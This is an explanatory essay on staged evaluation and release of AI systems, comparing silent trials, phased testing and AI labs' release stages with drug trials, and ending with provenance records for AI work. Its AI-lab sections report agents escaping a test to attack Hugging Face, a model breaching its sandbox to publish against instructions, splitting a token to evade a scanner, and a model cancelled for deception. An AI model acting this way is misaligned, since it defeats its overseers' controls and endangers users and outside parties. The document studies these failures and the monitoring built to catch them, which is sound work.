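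Researchers can run a medical AI on live patients in a silent trial, in which nobody acts on its output. Drugs have no equivalent, because researchers cannot learn what a drug does to patients without giving it to them.

These trials can reveal serious faults. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting kidneys swollen by a blockage in infants. The model scored 0.90 in development on AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen child with the condition than to one without it. It scored 0.50 on new patients in the silent trial, no better than tossing a coin, but the failure harmed nobody. The researchers found that the children's ages, the affected side and the format of the images had changed since development. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

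Researchers can also make a silent trial harder than ordinary practice. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* makes silent evaluation the second stage of its plan and requires tests on awkward inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before the third. Such scans might be too rare among ordinary cases to reveal a weakness.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which included 75 of the 891 articles it found, reports that researchers differ in what they call silent trials and in how they report them. A hospital that hears that a product has passed a silent trial therefore knows very little until it asks how many patients the trial included, how long it lasted and what the researchers compared the output with.

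Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration led by Melissa McCradden, is writing guidance. She would eventually like hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting an AI tool, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. This requirement seems reasonable for tools that use data the hospital already collects, because trying them silently costs little and puts patients at little risk.

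But a silent trial is only an early test. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes an AI that detected eye disease in people with diabetes. It matched specialists in a large study of past cases but then failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out. A silent trial in those clinics might have revealed the rejected images, but it would not have shown what a nurse does when a patient is waiting and the AI gives no result.

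### Clinical-style phases for AI

Several groups have tried to adapt the whole sequence of drug trials for AI. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) proposed a phased framework for medical AI, and argued that tests on stored data were not enough because an AI's effects depend on who uses it and where.

The review *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* proposes a more specific plan for AI that helps surgeons recognise the parts they must not cut when removing a gallbladder. Developers would first test a locked version of the model, which they no longer change, on data from other hospitals and later dates. They would then run it silently, and next try it in a few live operations to see how surgeons use it and how it fails. They would compare operations with and without it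 only after completing these steps. The plan requires stronger evidence the closer the AI's output comes to an irreversible cut.

This plan keeps the most useful feature of drug trials, which is that researchers test something different at each stage. It also avoids the mistake made with torcetrapib, of assuming that a better intermediate measure means better outcomes for patients. An AI may label anatomy accurately without preventing injuries, and major bile duct injuries are so rare that researchers will probably need many hospitals and years of follow-up to detect a benefit.

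*What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (Begoli, Bridges and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea beyond medicine, proposing four phases for AI tools that defend computer networks. Experts first examine the design. Testers then try the tool in a laboratory, and after that at large scale in a realistic imitation of a working network. Probation would begin only in the fourth phase, when organisations use the tool for real while somebody monitors it and can recall it.

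Begoli's team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had already done some of this work for the US government. They met with a few dozen companies and found that salesmanship obscured the merits of a design, which is one reason they also wanted laboratory tests. In one test, they ran 100,000 files through competing products. They had not yet completed a small pilot in real conditions. For that pilot, they suggested using undefended decoy computers as the equivalent of a placebo group.

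In medicine, too, developers tend to skip the later stages. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI medical devices that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. They could link only 2.5 per cent to a registered prospective trial, and only three devices had evidence from an evaluation of clinical effectiveness (HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026)). Some of these devices do simple jobs that may not need a large trial, but hospitals are using many AI products that lack the kind of evidence a Phase III trial provides.

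### How an AI system differs from a drug

The most important limit of the comparison with drugs is that an AI system may change between stages. Phase III builds on Phase I because the volunteers and the later patients take the same molecule. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a model's supplier may release a new version, or a product team may revise the model's instructions or the documents it consults. The product can then behave differently even if the rest of its code is unchanged, and its earlier test results may no longer apply.

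Frequent updates can make fixed phases unworkable. The insurer needs three months to collect 1,200 decisions. If the supplier replaces the model every month, the insurer will have 400 decisions from each of three systems, too few to judge any of them. If the insurer starts again after every update, it will never finish the first stage.

The insurer could freeze the system during each stage, as the plan for gallbladder surgery does for its early tests. This gives a clear result, but customers have to put up with known faults in the meantime, and the supplier may withdraw the old version. Alternatively, the insurer could accept that no phase is ever finished for good. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* recommends adaptive trials, which researchers can alter as results arrive, and routine monitoring to detect when a model needs another formal evaluation. This suits software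 better, but someone has to decide which changes are large enough to matter. Freezing seems better for early stages and dangerous work, where a clear answer is worth a few months without improvements.

Drugs occasionally change too, and one of the FDA's cases shows why even a modest change deserves suspicion. Olanzapine had a long record as an approved drug for schizophrenia when Eli Lilly developed a long-acting injection of it for patients who had trouble taking pills every day. That record did not cover the new way of giving the drug. Early studies of the injection raised no new safety concerns, but in Phase III some patients became deeply sedated or confused within hours of an injection, and a few lost consciousness. This happened after only 0.07 per cent of injections, so a study of 250 injections would have had about a 16 per cent chance of including at least one case. The FDA approved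 the injection on condition that health workers watch every patient for three hours after each dose.

An AI model's failures are also more likely to cluster than a drug's. Patients' bodies vary, so a drug that harms one person may not harm the next. Copies of an AI model share the same weaknesses, so if one copy misreads a certain kind of case, the others probably will too. *An Overview and Case Study of the Clinical AI Model Development* (Lu, Strout and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from work on a model to detect strokes in brain scans. The scans came from machines made by two manufacturers. Of the scans the model flagged, 95 per cent came from the manufacturer that dominated its data, while the scans it cleared were split evenly between the two. Patients shared an error because they had been scanned on the same make of machine.

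A count of cases can therefore exaggerate the evidence about an AI. Suppose 300 of the insurer's 1,200 claims are for burst pipes. If the AI has understood the rule on burst pipes, it will probably get nearly all of these claims right, and the 300th success adds little evidence beyond the first ten. These successes also don't show whether the AI understands the rule on subsidence. The insurer should count the kinds of claim it has tested as well as the total number, much as Utah now makes each group of medications pass separately.

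Because copies of an AI system share errors, their mistakes can be easier to trace and correct than harm from a drug. If an AI misreads a policy clause, the insurer can search for every other claim that involved the clause, reopen them all and correct every copy of the system at once. Doctors may struggle to work out who else is at risk after a drug harms a patient.

The contrast with drugs is not absolute, because people share weaknesses too. TGN1412 acted on a part of the immune system that all six men had in common, and all six fell ill. An AI model's failure is more like their case than like an ordinary side effect, so the rule about spacing applies especially to AI. A fault in the insurer's system would be more likely to affect everyone with the same kind of claim than one customer in a thousand, and it would do so as fast as the software could process the claims.

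Developers also treat failure differently. A drug that fails Phase III often goes no further, whereas developers usually repair an AI and try again, as the team with the kidney model did. This keeps good ideas from being abandoned too early, but each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck, and a developer who keeps testing on the same cases will gradually fit the system to them. Lu, Strout and their co-authors insist that once developers have used a set of test cases, they must collect a new one before continuing. The kidney researchers used two new sets of patients. An insurer that repairs its AI after a bad first stage should likewise judge it on new claims, even though it already has the adjusters' answers for the old ones.

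## How AI laboratories stage their releases

AI laboratories were releasing models in stages before most of the clinical-style plans for AI appeared. As with a new drug, more people use the model at each stage. But the laboratory usually decides for itself when to start the next stage, and it often holds a model back because it fears misuse, even when it is sure the model works.

### GPT-2 in 2019

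In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short opening for several convincing paragraphs. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI said it staged the release because people might use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online or produce spam.

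Before each release, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce convincing text with the model, how soon others were likely to copy it, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already available. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Readers in an outside study had found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, which OpenAI thought too unreliable to use alone. By then, other researchers had built a model of about the same size, so withholding the original offered very little protection.

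The staged release had a published record, but it lacked two of the other parts of a probation. OpenAI listed what it would consider but set no threshold for releasing or withholding the next version. It also could not reset the release, because anyone who had downloaded a version could keep it. The record was also a weak guide to the next stage, because each stage introduced a more capable model, and a small model that writes poor propaganda will have few abusers for that reason alone.

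OpenAI later concluded that it had been too careful. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a statement in which the company gave GPT-2 as an example of "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". OpenAI now favours iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from each one. But the quiet outcome in 2019 does not show that the delay was a mistake, because nobody knew beforehand how people would use the model, and nine months was a fairly short time to spend finding out.

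### The stages in 2026

A new OpenAI model now goes through research use, then staff use, then release to outsiders, which may start with a few selected partners. OpenAI described its protections at each stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 summarised them at length in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
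|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, inside isolated computer systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, for their ordinary work | The model's own alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Selected partners | Approved outside organisations | Vetting, in addition to the protections for general release |
| General release | The public | The model's own alignment, filters and later investigation of suspicious use |

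OpenAI regards the move from research to staff use as a major change in risk. At that point the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages, its source code and the systems it runs on. Few people use the model at this stage, but a single session can do a lot of damage. The insurer would run a similar risk if it gave its AI only 400 claims a month but let it edit the whole claims database. A limit on exposure therefore has to cover what the system can access as well as how many cases it handles.

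The research stage can be dangerous too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, about 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on their own) found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read a model's reasoning were not running on those tests. It took OpenAI a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

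OpenAI has since cut its most advanced training off from the internet. It also monitors all use of these models in research, partly because researchers sometimes use them on a larger scale than customers do. For example, it once set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

The new monitoring soon caught another escape. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected the activity within 15 minutes and that people began to investigate three minutes later, but they took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Another change may matter more, because the agent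 in September kept running for hours after the alarm. The system now stops a job automatically if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

### A long-running model in staff use

OpenAI's best-documented probation involved a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In about May 2026, the company announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In July, it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had given a limited number of staff monitored access to the model, and had paused access after the model did things that existing tests had not revealed.

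In the first of OpenAI's two main examples, the model entered a public contest during an internal evaluation. The goal was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had been told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules, which required entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, an isolated environment, should have blocked the submission. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted its entry.

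OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. This leak was harmless because it only revealed a better way to train a small model. If the model had published customers' data instead, closing the entry would have been just as ineffective, because people remember what a system has published even after a reset stops it.

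In the second example, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to retrieve their private solutions. A security scanner blocked it after it detected a token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. It explained, both in its messages to the user and in its written reasoning, that it was getting round the scanner.

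The tests had missed this kind of conduct partly because OpenAI had designed them for models that work for shorter periods. A persistent model has more chances to find a gap, and each of its steps may look acceptable on its own. OpenAI's controls also tended to check one action at a time, so they could block a forbidden action without detecting that the model was trying to reach the same result by another route.

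OpenAI made four changes before restoring access:

- It turned the failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, because its models had become worse at this as sessions went on.
- It built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

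To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources, but failed. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it could on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

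This is good evidence for the first premise of probation, that serious failures can appear while exposure is still small. OpenAI also acted on its record, which often doesn't happen. It limited access, kept enough of a record to reconstruct what went wrong, and used its power to reset.

The evidence for restoring access to the model is weaker. OpenAI did not say how many sessions staff had run, how often the model misbehaved before and after the changes, or what result would have kept access suspended. Without the number of sessions, several weeks without a serious incident could mean 50 sessions or 50,000. The replay also used situations that OpenAI already knew about, which is like the insurer testing a repaired AI on the claims it got wrong the first time. OpenAI warns that the model might not attempt the same misconduct in a replay, so the safeguards may not be the reason some runs showed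 no misconduct.

OpenAI had not applied the lesson across the company either. It disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, the day after it published this account. It had built a monitor for long sessions by staff, but around the same time it was running cybersecurity tests without its usual monitors.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's approval

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. The administration had asked for the limit because it feared that hackers might use the model, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an order that let the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was officially voluntary, and officials were still working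 out the process.

OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix security flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold. But the company acknowledged that Sol might pose unforeseen risks, especially when combined with other tools, and gave this as a reason for releasing it in phases.

OpenAI complied with the request but argued in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of government process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who could use them. Quartz (2026) reported that the general release began on 9 July, after the administration approved it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*, the approval came from the Department of Commerce, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation had run additional tests.

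The preview strictly limited exposure to the model but had no proper exit rule. OpenAI had promised wider availability in "the coming weeks", a rough date rather than a result to be reached. The government had no binding standards for releasing such a model, so it's hard to say what would have made officials refuse. OpenAI had not named the partners when the preview began, so outsiders could not ask them how the model was performing.

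Use by trusted partners was also a poor way to find out about misuse. A bank's security team may discover that the model makes mistakes, but it is very unlikely to use the model to attack a power station. Most of the useful evidence about misuse had to come from people who deliberately tried to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI had spent several weeks doing this before the launch. The government then ran its own tests during the preview, which also gave defenders a 13-day head start.

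OpenAI's objection is strong against an approval process with no published standard, but weaker against outside approval in general. Drug companies also have to wait for a regulator, but they know in advance roughly what evidence it expects. If a government published its tests and pass marks, OpenAI would face much less uncertainty, and the public could more easily see whether officials were too strict or too lenient.

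### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic restricts misuse in a different way, by selling one underlying model both as Fable, which anyone can buy, and as Mythos, which only vetted organisations can use. Preventing misuse depends mainly on who the customer is for Mythos and on how well the safeguards work for Fable.

This arrangement makes it easier to consider reliability separately from misuse. If Fable often gives wrong answers to ordinary questions, Mythos probably will too, because they share the same underlying model. But misuse of Mythos is hard to predict from Fable's record, because Mythos has fewer safeguards.

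Anthropic took the earlier versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline in June 2026, a few days after their public release, to comply with a directive from Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. The reset came from outside the company and did not follow a failure in the models' record of ordinary use. Fable had been unavailable for two weeks when OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 preview. A newer version of Fable is now back on general sale.

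Many cybersecurity experts opposed the directive. ABC News quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, who had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. He found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. He was in effect proposing that governments judge the risk of misuse by comparing what hackers can do with the new model to what they could do without it, just as the insurer compares its AI's errors to its clerks' errors.

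On this view, a restriction can become pointless even if the restricted model hasn't improved, as happened when other researchers matched GPT-2. Anthropic has said that wider release of models like Mythos depends on progress with safeguards. This is the right kind of condition for a restriction meant to prevent misuse, but outsiders will find it hard to check unless Anthropic also says how much progress is enough.

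### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI dealt with both kinds of risk. On September 1, *Path to Astra* announced that the company's next model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and launched GPT-6 Astra later that month.

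OpenAI planned to follow this in October with GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But on 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

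The main public concern about GPT-6 Astra was that people might misuse a capable model, while the main concern about GPT-6.1 Astra was that the model might harm people who used it honestly. Stronger safeguards against hackers would not have fixed the second problem, since an AI asked to tidy a folder could still delete the wrong files and then lie about it. The two risks can also combine, because a model that ignores limits is more dangerous if it can break into well-protected systems.

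The cancellation is the clearest evidence that OpenAI's final check can stop a release, even at short notice. OpenAI also found the problem before the public did, unlike in 2025, when the public discovered the problem with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI then had to withdraw. But OpenAI had not published the standard that the model failed to meet. "Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a near miss, but outsiders cannot tell whether the model deceived people in one test out of ten or one in a thousand.

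Several scientists who welcomed the decision raised this problem in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place, so developers need to show that the improvement holds elsewhere. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. His research has found that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent do not predict. A model that behaves well alone on one employee's computer might therefore misbehave when a customer runs hundreds of copies together.

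Seven weeks later OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the next Astra model, which it did release. The report includes a chapter on staff use and a section on one form of deception. Publishing such evidence helps, but the public still needs to know whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard that GPT-6.1 failed, because an exit rule has little effect if a company can change the standard between attempts without telling anyone.

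### The rules for moving between stages

Under the rules OpenAI described in November 2026, a model and the safeguards around it must pass a safety review before each new stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that before staff use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily people could detect misconduct. A model is easier to monitor, for example, if it writes down its intention to cheat. Some tests check for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions. Others replay past sessions in which staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model would behave.

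Before general release, OpenAI runs more tests, including automated attacks on the safeguards, and publishes the results in a system card. Outside testers also examine its most capable models. OpenAI reviews the warnings its monitors raised during staff use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. This review is the closest the process comes to a separate record that follows the system from one stage to the next.

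Most of OpenAI's thresholds concern danger rather than reliability. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It sorts models into tiers by how much they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also has three tiers for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection, including by people or software reading its reasoning. OpenAI describes most of these three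 tiers as exploratory.

The framework sets some test scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a new tier, but the final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. Some judgment is unavoidable when the feared event has never happened, because nobody can measure the rate of catastrophes in a small trial. But deception and disobedience occur often enough to measure, as GPT-6.1 Astra showed. OpenAI could set a maximum rate for them, as Utah set a minimum rate of agreement with physicians for Legion Health's AI.

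When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risks, its framework requires it to write down why they are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might make that reasoning fail. This requirement would be useful in any probation. If OpenAI published those conditions, they would amount to rules for a reset.

The framework also gives considerable discretion to the people who apply it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees these decisions and can stop a release. The board committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions.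 He said the company had not resisted.

Not For Private Gain finds this encouraging but notes that nobody has said when or why the committee used its powers. It also doubts that the committee can examine such technical decisions closely, because its members work part-time and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. Two formal delays could mean that the committee is firm or that it lets nearly everything through. Telling which requires knowing how many models it considered and how serious their problems were.

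OpenAI has admitted that its rules need improvement. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began to rewrite its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Not For Private Gain argues that the company should have written the rules for a Critical model before it had one. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before advanced training continues. OpenAI says it aspires to make these documents "safety cases", the detailed arguments from evidence that industries such as aviation use.

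### Learning through use, and its critics

The laboratories argue for gradual release partly because testing has limits. OpenAI argues that tests will always miss something, so it is better to discover surprises while few people have access and somebody can intervene. In the statement quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner.

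The long-running model supports the first part of this argument, because monitored use revealed its worst habits before the public had access. But the argument justifies only as much exposure as the laboratory needs to learn. If a month of use by 100 employees would reveal a fault, the laboratory has no safety reason to give the model to a million customers to find it.

Critics make a strong case that staff use is already deployment. An employee who asks a model to change the company's code is using it for real work, and the model may harm people outside the company if it escapes its limits. Staff use is therefore a form of probation, unlike shadow mode. Rules in other industries restrict what people may do with dangerous germs and new chemicals inside the laboratory, long before anyone sells a product.

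OpenAI's legal commitments protect the public least at this stage, when the model is newest and the company knows least about it. OpenAI says that its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models it has released, and covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from models that evade oversight. The *Preparedness Framework* does apply to staff use. But as Not For Private Gain points out, it is the narrower *Frontier Governance Framework* that exposes OpenAI to penalties under California's AI safety law if the company breaks it.

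The November rules are an improvement because they require a review before staff use and monitoring throughout. But they are still largely the company's own rules, which it can change. Altman had also said he would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme announced in November appears to be much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

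The other criticism is that commercial pressure sets the release dates. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two more GPT-6 models in September 2026 and was planning another Astra for October. This left little time to learn from the public's use of one model before launching the next. Not For Private Gain also notes that two new members of OpenAI's boards run companies that are important OpenAI customers, and that OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware forbid its directors to consider shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, but outsiders can rarely check what the directors considered.

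The events before the Hugging Face attack suggest that haste was a problem. A team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed such tests three days later. Nobody acted firmly enough on these warning signs. Commercial pressure may have contributed, though people also make this mistake without a deadline, because each odd event seems minor when it happens.

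Commercial plans evidently do not decide everything. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch and paused advanced training in both August and September, which must have been expensive. Commercial plans may matter more in borderline cases, where a little optimism is enough for a doubtful result to be judged a pass. A laboratory could guard against this by publishing, before staff use begins, the number of sessions it wants to observe and the rate of serious misconduct that would stop the release. It would then be much harder to lower the standard in the week before a launch.

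## Keeping a separate record of what the AI did

A good record needs an entry for each piece of work so that people can trace a fault. It also needs totals so that they can tell whether the fault is common. OpenAI's published account of its long-running model described individual failures in detail but gave no totals.

### What goes into the record

Suppose the insurer changes its trial so that the AI drafts each decision and an adjuster reviews the draft before the customer receives it. The record for one claim might look like this:

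| Entry | Example | What the insurer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what produced the draft | The AI, from the customer's form and photographs | Count the AI's work apart from the clerks' |
| Version | The supplier's March model, with the insurer's April instructions | Find the other claims that this version handled |
| Review | One adjuster read the whole file before the letter went out | Separate checked work from unchecked work |
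| Changes | The AI offered £900 and the adjuster raised it to £1,400 | Count the errors that the adjuster caught |
| Later outcome | Ten months later, an ombudsman awarded the customer another £300 | Find errors that the adjuster missed |

The insurer has to keep the AI's original draft as well as the final letter. If the adjuster types £1,400 over the AI's £900, the file will show £1,400 as the AI's offer. The last row stays empty for months, so somebody has to fill it in later.

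Software can keep part of such a record automatically. *Tracybot* (2026) describes an add-on for a programmer's editor that links each AI-written line of code to the conversation that produced it and shows which model wrote each reply. A programmer who finds a faulty line can jump to the other lines from the same task. The tool attributes all remaining code to a human, so code pasted from an unsupported chatbot would presumably count as human work.

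These records are also easy to lose. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that programmers often combine the small steps of a change into one before adding it to a project, which erases the marks that AI tools leave on the separate steps. Some tools, including the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex, leave no trackable mark by default.

### Labels, separate counts and exclusion

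An operator can label each item that is the AI's work, as is done with each prescription that Doctronic's AI renews. The operator can also count the AI's results separately, and can go further by leaving them out of the main total. Labeling the work doesn't require a separate count, and results that are counted separately can still be included in the total.

Leaving the AI's results out of published figures can mislead the public. If a bad AI that wrongly refused 9 per cent of claims took over half the insurer's claims from clerks with a 3 per cent error rate, customers would face an error rate of 6 per cent. The insurer's published rate would stay at 3 per cent if it excluded the AI's claims.

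Excluding an AI's results from the main total is more useful when that total serves as a benchmark. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where people estimate the chances of future events, let bots take part but keep their forecasts out of the human aggregate. If the aggregate included the bots, comparing them with it would partly mean comparing them with themselves. One developer with hundreds of similar bots could also shift the aggregate.

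### Wikipedia's bots and X's AI note writers

Wikipedia's bot policy requires every bot, a program that edits pages automatically, to have approval and its own account. The separate account keeps the bot's edits in one list that anyone can open and check. Before approving a bot, volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group usually allow a short trial, limited to a certain number of edits or days, and examine the results. The account does not show which version of the program made each edit, so the owner has to record that separately.

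The social network X has a similar arrangement for Community Notes, short comments that users write to correct or explain other people's posts. A note appears in public only if people with different perspectives rate it as helpful. In 2025 X began to let AI systems write notes. Like people, they must earn the right to write notes through their contributions, and X marks their notes as AI-written, according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. The same algorithm scores notes by people and by AI.

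At first, AI writers could write notes only on posts for which users had requested one. *X opens up to Community Notes written by AI bots* explains that they also gain or lose abilities according to how helpful people find their notes. X's developer guide describes a test mode in which the public cannot see the notes. X therefore has most of the parts of a probation, including a way to take work away from an AI that does badly. The main weakness of this system is that it judges AI writers by how helpful readers find their notes, and readers may find a note helpful when it contains errors they cannot detect.

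### The Linux kernel's tag

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most servers and on Android phones, tried labelling AI-assisted changes and largely gave it up in 2026. In the documentation for version 7.1, they told contributors who had used AI to add a line beginning "Assisted-by" to the description of their change, naming the tool and the model version. Only a human could sign the statement certifying a contribution's origin.

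In a message to the kernel's mailing list, Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the documentation, recalled two reasons for recording the model. If a court ruled against a model in a copyright case, developers could find the code that model might have tainted. They could also find the code a model wrote if that model turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw. He did not know whether either use would ever prove valuable.

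Compliance was poor. Version 7.0 had only 31 tagged changes. Corbet counted 706 in the first test release of version 7.2, about 5 per cent of the total, but he also described "widespread ignoring of the disclosure rule". The increase could mean that people were using AI more or disclosing it more often. Nobody could tell which without knowing how many people had left the tag out.

Christian Brauner, another developer, complained that the tags gave AI companies free advertising. In an exchange that Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026) quoted, Theodore Ts'o pointed out that some contributors use unreleased models whose names are secret. In July Corbet circulated Brauner's proposal to shorten the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags. The developers adopted the shorter form, which no longer identified the model and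 so was useless for both purposes Corbet had recalled.

The tags could still have shown roughly how much AI-assisted code was entering the kernel. But in September, TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* noted that nobody had published a count for the latest test release, and that a count would be too low anyway.

Some maintainers wanted to keep the tag. Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that it was already useful for many changes in his parts of the kernel, and Jori Koolstra suggested adding a few words on what the AI had done. But Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the developers dropped the requirement in October. They still want contributors to describe their use of AI in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes. That helps reviewers during the review, but AI use will be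 much harder to count later because the cover letter is not part of the description stored with each change.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, argues that if the kernel now gets worse, it will be hard to find out whether AI-generated code is responsible. This is a fair criticism of the new rule, but the old tags could not have settled the question either while so many contributors ignored them.

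### Draft errors and review

Even a perfect label cannot show how good the AI is if a person corrects its work. Suppose the insurer's AI drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. The adjuster corrects 40 of those, and the other ten reach customers. The joint record shows an error rate of 1 per cent, but the AI's own error rate was 5 per cent and the adjuster missed 20 per cent of its errors.

The insurer needs to keep three numbers: the draft error rate, the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and the final error rate. If the reviewer never spoils a correct draft, they are related by a simple formula:

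final error = draft error × (1 − catch rate)

Very different teams can produce the same final rate.

| Who drafts and who reviews | Draft error | Catch rate | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI and the adjuster | 5% | 80% | 1% |
| A better AI and a less careful adjuster | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| A worse AI and a more careful adjuster | 10% | 90% | 1% |
| A clerk and the first adjuster | 3% | 80% | 0.6% |

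An insurer that saw only the final rates could not tell the first three teams apart, although customers would face error rates of 5, 2 and 10 per cent without the reviewer. It might also compare the AI's reviewed work, at 1 per cent, with the clerks' unreviewed work, at 3 per cent, and conclude that the AI was better, even though the clerks make fewer errors when the same adjuster checks both.

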